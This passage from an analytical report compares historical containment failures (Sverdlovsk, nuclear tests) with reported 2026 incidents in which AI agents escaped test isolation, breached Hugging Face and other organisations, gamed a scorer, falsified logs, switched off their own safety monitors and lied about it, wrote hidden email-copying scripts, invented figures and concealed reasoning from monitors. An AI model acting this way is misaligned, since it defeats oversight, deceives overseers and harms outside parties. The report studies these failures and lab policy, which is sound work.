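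But choosing cautious numbers doesn't help with a reaction nobody has thought of. In the lithium mistake, for example, the designers left out a source of energy altogether. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had considered several reactions besides nitrogen with nitrogen, yet still allowed for the "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. Ord's proposal for a second, independent team is most useful here, since people who start from scratch may not leave out the same thing.

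### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

On Monday 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a Soviet military microbiology facility in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, list 66 people who died and 11 who survived. (Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the outbreak as an example of the risks of a technology race, but they date it to 1982 and put the deaths at over 100.)

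Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the medical records, so Meselson and colleagues had to reconstruct the outbreak from gravestones, autopsy notes, interviews with families and a list of the dead that the Russian government had used to pay compensation. Their map showed that most patients had spent their days in a strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Farther along the same line, livestock had died in six villages, one of them 50 kilometres away. Five patients lived and worked elsewhere but had attended army reserve classes inside the strip, starting on 2 April. Between the start of the classes and the first illnesses, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April.

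The cause seems to have been a missing filter. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that someone removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody replaced it, so the machines ran for several hours without one. It also reports witness estimates of about 105 deaths. Meselson and colleagues think the official list may include most or all of the dead, but nobody can be sure without the hospital records.

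There is little direct evidence of what the staff believed about the danger. They knew that anthrax kills, since the facility had a filter. But the government had housed about 5,000 people inside the compound, which suggests that it either trusted the containment or cared more about other things. The Scientist's *Matthew Meselson* notes that the facility was developing biological weapons in violation of an international agreement. Outsiders could not check the containment, because inviting inspectors would have meant admitting the violation.

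Secrecy may also have made the accident deadlier. Doctors did not confirm that the disease was anthrax until 11 April, nine days after the release. At least 21 people had died by the end of that day, according to the dates that Meselson and colleagues collected. Officials at the facility later said they had not known of any escape. If anyone there did know about the filter, they could have phoned the city's hospitals and told doctors what to look for.

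Emery-Xu and colleagues say that Soviet biologists named fear of the United States as a reason to put performance ahead of safety. The United States had publicly given up its biological weapons in 1969, so this was another race against a rival that had stopped, though the Soviet side may not have believed it. Rivalry helps explain why the programme existed and was secret, but not why the filter was missing, since workers could just as easily have forgotten one in a vaccine factory.

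### How far the comparison with AI goes

The atmosphere calculation is the most reassuring of these cases, but probably the least like AI. Physicists understood nuclear forces well enough to compare energy gains and losses on paper. AI developers have no equation for the chance that a system will escape containment, so they rely mostly on tests, as the planners did after the Mike test.

Sverdlovsk is the most literal containment failure, but the anthrax spores escaped passively, carried out by the air where a filter was missing. A capable AI system might search for such a gap, behave well while people are watching and use the gap later. Containment that holds a pathogen for years could therefore fail quickly with such a system. But developers can sometimes switch off an AI system after it escapes, which nobody can do with spores. They can also test a system thousands of times, whereas Mike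 was the only device of its size the Americans had set off before Bravo.

All three cases come from secret government weapons programmes. Ord expects more companies to be involved in future technologies, hopefully without the pressures of a world war. He also warns against relying too much on the history of the bomb alone.

Adding two more famous cases doesn't show whether rivalry makes accidents more likely. Suppose 50 laboratories handle dangerous pathogens, 40 of them in countries that are racing a rival and ten in countries that are not. If one in ten of each kind has a serious accident, four of the five accidents will have happened under rivalry, even though rivalry made no difference. To find out whether it does, a historian would also have to count the laboratories that had no accident, and little is written about those.

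Projects that somebody stopped in time are even harder to find. Later in the 1954 series, another bomb was ready that might have been the most powerful the United States had ever tested. Alvin Graves, the scientific director, told his superiors that such a large explosion wasn't sufficiently justified, and they cancelled the test. Kunkle and Ristvet mention this only in passing, in a book about the test that went wrong. Nobody would have been left to record the opposite result at Trinity, so we can learn little about how good the checking was from the world's survival, and much more from the later physics.

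### When scientists held back

Scientists have sometimes held back despite a rival. In March 1939, Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and Enrico Fermi met in New York to discuss whether to publish their results on nuclear chain reactions. Fermi wanted to publish, but the other two did not, and he accepted the majority's decision. Ord points out that Bostrom and colleagues recommend this kind of vote as a remedy for the unilateralist's curse.

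Leo Szilard's 1939 attempt to keep fission results secret failed because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team had not agreed to it. The team published its results in *Nature* in March and April, and by the end of April Germany had held a secret meeting on fission. Later attempts went better. Fermi withheld his measurements of graphite, a material that can be used in reactors, and the Germans, who had measured it badly, relied instead on scarce heavy water. In May 1940, Louis Turner delayed a paper on what would become the plutonium bomb because Szilard asked him to. But rivalry was a reason for this secrecy, since it held back Germany without holding back the scientists' own work.

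The recombinant DNA pause is a better example, because the scientists who took part gave up some of their own work. In 1974, biologists had just learned to join genes from different organisms. A group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked laboratories around the world to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where scientists agreed to resume most of the work under containment rules that became stricter as the estimated risk rose. For some experiments, they called for bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Regulators relaxed the rules within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

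None of these biologists broke the pause, although they were competing for discoveries and prizes. It probably helped that the pause was short and covered only a few kinds of experiment, which left everyone with plenty of other work. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and many of their leaders knew each other. A laboratory that came second would have lost some credit but survived. A biologist who cheated could also have gained from the forbidden experiment only by publishing it, which would have exposed her. An AI company that broke a pause could gain from the new model in secret by using it for its own research.

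## Containment failures at AI companies in 2026

Until 2026, arguments about AI containment relied mostly on theory and on comparisons with bombs and bacteria. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. A week after the attack ended, OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible.

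An escape can happen even when a developer has judged the risk correctly, since a 5 per cent risk means that containment will fail one time in twenty. How the developer responds to warnings is better evidence of what it believed, and OpenAI had several warnings before July.

### What OpenAI expected its isolation to do

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well an AI system can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, describes the agents' environment. Each agent had its own isolated workspace, and OpenAI controlled network access separately. Agents could get the outside software they needed from a shared internal service without contacting the internet directly. OpenAI says it was balancing security against usefulness, given how it understood the threat at the time.

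OpenAI had also switched off safeguards used in its public products, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. Most of the agents that caused the trouble ran on a prototype that the company never intended to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT could make them more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems. Leaving these out made the test more informative, but it also made OpenAI rely much more heavily on the isolation.

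### Warnings from May to July

On 8 May, an agent in an OpenAI training run tried to get onto the internet and failed. It needed files it could not reach for a task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible. Within days, other agents were leaving notes for one another on the shared service. By 26 May, some had reached the internet. At about the same time, an internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden access.

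On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were exchanging messages, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. By then, agents had taken administrator control of the shared service, and their activity crashed it on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered the break-in and took the service offline. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses it had found, and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again on 8 July.

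Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The decisions of 27 June and 7 July are stronger evidence than the attack that OpenAI underestimated how hard containment is. In June, staff saw agents doing something nobody had authorised and decided it could continue. In July, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and treated the environment as safe enough to use, although its agents had just shown they could find ones it didn't know about.

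OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board, or understand why it mattered, when they made the July repairs. Yet one team had seen it in May, and the staff on call had seen it in June. The race models assume each developer has a single estimate of the danger, but a real company can underestimate a danger that some of its employees have already noticed.

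### How long OpenAI took to find out

The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, a non-profit evaluator, and one at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. It reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that began on 8 July. About 1,200 of them used a new message board, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

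If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 6 per cent of the agents used the board. Even a fault that affects so few agents can matter, because these agents shared what they learned, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private collections of its software. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed connected with the tests (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*).

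Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked it whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alarm flagged other agent activity inside OpenAI's systems, and about five and a half hours later responders began stopping the tests. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. It had already done so, which is how OpenAI discovered that the two companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

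OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to connect it with its own agents. It might have taken longer if the agents had not also caused trouble inside the company.

After 20 July, OpenAI cut the test environment's network access, removed the shared service from it and locked away the prototype. Its August plan called for several independent barriers, so that no single failure would let an agent out. Automatic monitors would read the models' reasoning and notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting a problem. The company expected staff to pause the activity if they could not confirm within another 30 minutes that a severe alert was false. OpenAI believes this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but by August OpenAI already knew what signs to look for.

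### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI says its agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks online, but Wijk and colleagues say they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they expected the scorer to check how they had got each answer and reject any they had not earned. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to defeat, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

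The difference affects what a developer should fix. Hiding the answers better would help if the agents were trying to find them, but agents that already had the answers and were trying to fool the scorer would still have had a reason to break out.

Both accounts put much of the blame on impossible tasks. In OpenAI's internal tests, 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) had not been solved by any model, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Removing these tasks would probably have taken away much of the motive. OpenAI says it also tries to fix such tasks in training, but runs so many tasks that it can't easily ensure every one is solvable.

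The accounts also differ on whether agents managed to falsify records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Both may be right if they are describing different records, but it matters whether they are, because investigators depend on such records to find out what happened.

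Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July and could remove any non-public information from what they published. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They stand by their conclusions, but admit that when drafting and deciding on redactions they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future.

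On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that the team was too small and its questions too narrow. One argued that nobody should call such an arrangement independent. The criticism of the scope is fair, since the investigators had no mandate to examine the earlier escapes in training or the later break-in at OpenAI itself. But the report doesn't read like a company statement. It contradicts OpenAI on the motive, and it describes agents that recognised the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. (At least one refused, reasoning: "This is malicious activity, I should avoid it.")

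### Other companies and shared mistakes

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These include much more than break-ins, so their number is a poor measure of how often containment fails at any one company.

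Some of these companies may have been relying on the same mistaken assumptions. ExploitGym was written outside OpenAI and accidentally included impossible tasks, so any rival that used it would have given its own agents the same reason to cheat. An outside evaluator that tests several companies' models could also spread a mistake. If the evaluator wrongly believed that its test environment could not reach real organisations, every client that trusted it would share the error, and none would learn much from seeing rivals run the same tests without concern.

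### Failures after the repairs

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent trying to identify the author of a blog post during a training run got past the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the improvements OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient.

According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, monitors flagged the agent about 15 minutes after it reached the chatbot, and a person began to examine the case three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours, a delay Stan (2026) also reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. If staff had treated the alert as severe and followed the August rule, they would have paused the run after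 about 50 minutes unless they could show the alert was false.

OpenAI then looked for similar cases and found some that its monitors had rated less serious than the company expected. In some of these, the agent had not found the information it was looking for, and OpenAI's process had treated this as a sign that the agent had not got out, even though it had sent requests to outside services. The mistake resembles the one in June because both times people or systems gave a harmless explanation for evidence of an escape.

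OpenAI's detection times seem to have improved a great deal:

| What the agents did | When it happened | When OpenAI recognised it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered an Australian health-services portal without permission | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days |
| Attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 9 days from the start |
| Reached a public chatbot from a training run | 20 September | 20 September | About 15 minutes |

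Some of the improvement must be real, since the new monitors detected incidents within minutes. But the table overstates it, because incidents that take longer to detect are added later. An escape on 20 September that took as long to find as the Australian one would not have been found until mid-November. By late September, OpenAI had begun a review of past agent activity that it expected to take several months.

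It is less clear that OpenAI had become better at judging whether its containment would hold. It repaired its test environment in early July, and agents escaped within two days. It made much larger repairs over the summer, and an agent escaped in September. Suppose a developer believes that each set of repairs has a 90 per cent chance of working. If it is right, and the outcomes are independent, both sets will fail only 1 per cent of the time. If the true chance is 50 per cent, both will fail 25 per cent of the time. Two failures are too few to measure how optimistic a developer is, but they should make it much less confident about the third set of repairs.

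In October, agents interfered with the monitoring that OpenAI now relied on. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two internal coding jobs. On 3 October, an agent instructed not to send messages on the workplace chat app switched off safety alerts meant for the security team. On 6 October, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI had also seen agents launch software with the monitoring switched off in several other cases. It admitted that it had no satisfying explanation and could not say whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring.

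These cases weaken the argument that layered protections make containment reliable. If an agent can switch off the monitor while doing something else, a developer can't count the monitor as a separate layer.

On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them, as Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports. OpenAI suspects, but says it is uncertain, that the behaviour came from training intended to make models resist prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that a model will read. If so, work on one safety problem may have helped to cause another.

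### How many failures there have been

OpenAI now publishes incidents more quickly, but much of what it disclosed in September was months old. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists six incidents disclosed that month, at least two of which OpenAI had discovered on 25 May. In one of these, a model used somebody's exposed access key without permission, failed to find the earnings figures it was looking for, and made some up. Under its new rules, OpenAI aims to report straightforward cases within six business days.

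OpenAI also notified dozens of organisations whose systems its agents may have misused. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control* lists the US Census Bureau, the Department of Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission among the bodies whose websites were involved. OpenAI says the government data its agents reached in those cases was public. It also found at least 53 cases in which an agent had taken an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and moved it elsewhere. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, but OpenAI conceded that this use was inappropriate.

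California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK, his complaint says the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. No court has tested these claims, and the larger figure is not a count of successful attacks. If both numbers are right, OpenAI made only about a third of the incidents public.

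Even a complete list of failures would not give a failure rate, because that also requires the number of attempts. Eighty escapes could mean that containment stopped 20 per cent of 100 attempts or 99.9 per cent of 80,000. OpenAI mentions some attempts that its controls blocked but gives no total. Comparing companies by the number of incidents they disclose is also unfair to those with better monitoring, which finds more failures. METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers examine the most serious ones. Including blocked attempts in these logs would make them much more useful for estimating whether future containment will work.

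### Whether competition was to blame

OpenAI attributes the July attack to impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their assigned work. It also accepts that its security controls were too weak. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* repeats a more general explanation that the company gave Axios in September, in which it blamed insufficient controls and models that had advanced faster than it expected. That is close to a direct admission of underestimation, though OpenAI says only that it underestimated the pace of its models' progress.

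None of these explanations mentions a deadline or a rival. Neither do the main findings of Wijk and colleagues, who studied how the agents behaved, not why managers made their decisions. Bonta comes closest to a claim about competition. In the L.A. Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". This is an allegation, and a company can put growth ahead of safety even without a close rival.

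Some of OpenAI's decisions look hurried. For example, it resumed cyber tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over part of the test environment, and it gives no reason in its account for restarting so soon. It may have worried about losing its lead, or it may have believed it had fixed the problem. The prototype behind most of the July activity was not meant for release, so its tests were not delaying a launch, although a research model can still help a company in a race to build the next one.

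There is therefore good evidence that OpenAI overestimated its containment, but its account contains no direct evidence that a race caused this mistake or led the company to act on it. The lawsuit may eventually bring out records of why OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July and who wanted them finished, and those records could provide such evidence. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI has so far answered subpoenas mostly with public information and heavily edited letters.

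The lawsuit also leaves open whether OpenAI missed the danger or accepted it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of testing models that it "knew to be dangerous", but also of having "ignored or missed" signs of escape. OpenAI isolated its models because it knew they could be dangerous, but it seems to have misjudged the isolation. On the available evidence, the July incident looks most like what Critch and Krueger call involuntary deployment, in which a team takes a system's danger seriously but overestimates its own security.

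### Configuration mistakes or early losses of control

OpenAI and its critics agree on most of the events but not on how worrying they are. OpenAI calls the July attack an outlier that required a rare combination of circumstances. The models were running without their usual safeguards, and the company has since strengthened its controls and published far more than the law required. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the lawsuit targets one company for a problem that all the big AI developers have found, according to The Vanguard USA. On this reading, companies configured some tests badly, found the mistakes, and disclosed them so that others could avoid them.

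Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI knew it was involved. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, accuses OpenAI of keeping another incident quiet.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, takes the more alarming view. He told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. He pointed out that agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure and broken into Hugging Face, and warned that something similar could happen in financial markets. His account conflates the two incidents, although separating them is hardly more reassuring. Some of the agents that broke into OpenAI's systems on 19 July came from a different model and used what earlier agents had left behind.

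In September, a United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI's agents meet part of that definition. The company failed to constrain them for weeks, but once responders understood what was happening, they shut the agents down. Nobody has reported agents resisting a shutdown or copying themselves somewhere OpenAI could not reach. It therefore seems fair to add "early" and "temporary" to Russell's description.

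However, calling the cause a configuration mistake does not count against his view. Large computer systems nearly always contain mistakes, most of which do no harm because nobody finds them. OpenAI warns that a group of capable agents may find and exploit a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment. Its agents found another way out less than two days after the company brought its repaired service back online on 6 July.

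## How AI companies have weighed delay against competition

A company that finds its containment has failed can stop work until it understands why, but its rivals don't have to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic had both decided in advance how far their safety rules should depend on what competitors did. In the second half of 2026, both stopped some of their work, mostly for a few weeks at a time.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

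In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards it needs for its most dangerous models. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, and would make only adjustments that did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce any adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

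OpenAI reasoned that once a careless rival has released a dangerous system, OpenAI's own safeguards can do less to reduce the risk to the world. That makes sense for misuse, because refusing to help with a cyberattack achieves little if another company's model will help. It makes much less sense for containment, because one company's escaped system doesn't make another company's escape any less harmful. If two systems each have an independent 10 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 19 per cent. OpenAI's conditions might rule out weaker containment for this reason, but OpenAI itself would judge whether they do.

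To use the clause, OpenAI would also need to know what safeguards its rivals have. In November 2026 it admitted making major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause development if it could not make its systems adequately safe. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

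Anthropic would seldom have such a lead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A rule that lets a company race whenever its rivals are close therefore allows racing under the conditions that make it tempting.

In June, Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival will always refuse. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer thezvi objects that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a Californian law, SB 53, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He takes this as a sign that companies will give regulators one document and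 follow another.

But in one respect Anthropic was more cautious than its new policy required. In the month it dropped the pledge, it was already holding back a model called Mythos. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

OpenAI has also made a looser commitment. In *our principles*, the company says it expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. This at least treats rivals as possible partners, but the document gives no test for when such a period has begun, so a company that underestimates the danger could sincerely believe that it hasn't.

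### OpenAI stops and starts again

The two companies announced five notable delays between August and November 2026:

| When | What the company held back | What came before | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: some training of its latest models | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
| August | Anthropic: outside cyber tests and some higher-risk training | Its models' breaches of three organisations | Several weeks |
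| September | OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models | An agent's escape to a public chatbot | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards |
| September | OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Worrying results in internal tests | No new date announced at the time |
| November | Anthropic: the first stage of training for its next model | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks |

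The August pause, which Axios reported on 18 August, covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for models that OpenAI was preparing to release. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. It had also stopped internal work on a new model, GPT-6 Astra, wherever that work did not meet its strengthened controls.

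OpenAI began releasing Astra six days after restarting the largest run. By then it had placed Astra at its highest risk level for cyber capability, but it had not yet reviewed its agents' past activity. Competitors did not delay their releases either; xAI, for example, released Grok 4.6 on 12 August.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. After the escape of 20 September, the company stopped training and testing its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools such as web browsers. The Associated Press also linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed government websites. In *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay of 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman say the pause came at a "real competitive cost".

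That is plausible, although the loss is hard to measure. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the escape. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the last of these, Gemini 4 Neon, came first on an independent index of coding agents. Google had its own reason for caution. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google's Gemini AI broke into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May.

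Despite the September pause, some of OpenAI's agents were doing coding jobs inside the company by 3 October, when one of them switched off its safety alerts. These agents may have run on less capable models, or OpenAI may already have resumed some of the paused work.

According to the Associated Press, OpenAI planned to resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. This condition is weak because OpenAI had already overestimated its repairs twice and could do so again. A stronger condition would be one that outsiders could check. For example, OpenAI could have promised to restart only after staff had stopped a series of surprise test escapes within the 60 minutes that its August rules allow.

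On 28 September, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. KTVU reports that the company's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that OpenAI spoke of balancing the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters reports that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorisation in internal tests. OpenAI acted on a warning before the model reached the public, as a developer with accurate beliefs and some patience would.

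A model held back from release is still inside the company, which is where the July attack began. OpenAI also kept developing its models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that by 22 November the company was publishing measurements of a later model, GPT-6.2, and had a stronger one internally.

### Anthropic delays a model that it has not built

Anthropic's summer pauses, which it described in a 31 August post, affected risky tests and training more than its products. Its November delay, by contrast, applied to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Postponing pretraining delays having the more capable system at all.

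In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its latest model from November to January. The main reasons were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Copying the weights copies the model, whether a person does it or the model does. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if safety work had not gone well enough by January.

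Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial". If Anthropic's lead over its nearest American rival is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. He puts the usual American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months, and six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a 12-week delay would have in 2025, but the safety staff still get only six weeks to work, unless AI speeds up their work as well.

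Anthropic also postponed the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. But many of its products were already available, including the models Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it had released on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

Outsiders can't easily check the delay. Archimedes, a commenter on LessWrong, suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for the next stage of their training, as it would have done anyway. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. But the same critic found the delay among the risks to investors in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before its stock market listing. He accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because a company that lies in a prospectus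 can face legal penalties.

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The company wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei considers the wait a small first step towards a speed limit.

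The more useful a new model is, the more time researchers lose by waiting to use it. If the new model would let them work 20 per cent faster than the old one, a 14-day wait loses them just over two days, because they could have done the same work with the new model in a little under 12. If it would double their speed, they lose seven days. The wait therefore has little effect when self-improvement is slow and more when it is fast, which is roughly how a limit on the speed of self-improvement should work.

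Anthropic has exempted safety research from the 14-day wait and decides for itself what counts as safety research. A better method for finding mistakes in a model's reasoning, for example, might serve both safety and other purposes. Tech Trenches compares the wait to the written rules he gives his coding agents. One agent twice ignored an instruction in capital letters. The rule would be more convincing if an outside evaluator could see what the new model was doing during the 14 days.

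### Whether competition prevents restraint

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down somewhat in 2026 while competitors released new models, so the strongest version of the race argument, that no company will slow down alone, is false. Both companies also survived commercially. Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months and in November still carried out the largest stock market listing on record, raising $81 billion.

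The evidence better fits a weaker version, that competition may have made the companies wait for clearer evidence of danger before they stopped, and made them resume sooner. Of the five delays in the table, three followed escapes or break-ins and a fourth followed bad test results. Most covered part of the company's work and lasted weeks. But nobody can observe what the companies would have done without rivals. The announced delays are also a biased sample, because a company has little reason to announce that it considered a pause and decided against it.

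Amodei gives competition as one reason for not stopping entirely. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also thinks AI has great benefits and that Anthropic can build it safely, and he promises that the company would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

He presents Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company shows that responsible practices are possible and others adopt them. For example, when a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. thezvi objects that rivals copy both the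 speed and the safety practices, so the tradeoff is bad if even the best company's safety is inadequate.

RogerDearnaley, another LessWrong commenter, uses a numerical example to make the case for carrying on. In the example, a careful company that hurries has about an 80 per cent chance of a good result, while any rival that hurries has about a 60 per cent chance. If the careful company stops alone, it leaves the race to its rivals and lowers the chance of a good result by 20 percentage points.

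This argument depends on the 20-point gap, which the company has to estimate for itself. If its true chance is also 60 per cent, stopping unilaterally does not make the outcome any less safe, and might give everyone more time. If two companies each believe they are the careful one, both will hurry for the sake of safety. thezvi raises a related objection to Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic discovers the danger. He sees no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why the company would notice if it couldn't. The promise offers little protection against a danger the company fails to notice.

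### What the share price shows

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher, at $106.45, on the day Amodei announced the delay. The rise doesn't necessarily show that safety pays. Investors who had read the prospectus already knew about a delay of more than a month. The shares had also fallen below their original sale price six days earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, so part of the rise may have been a recovery.

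Tech Trenches also reports that MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay, so the price could have risen whether investors liked the delay, slightly disliked it or ignored it. The rise does suggest that they didn't regard a six-week delay as a disaster, which is some evidence against the idea that a short pause would ruin a leading company.

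### What employees reportedly fear

Some people close to these decisions think the companies are still going too fast. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said unreleased models had become difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

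Several employees accused executives of underestimating the danger, saying they had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Others feared that executives would choose profit over safety, which would mean accepting a danger they understood.

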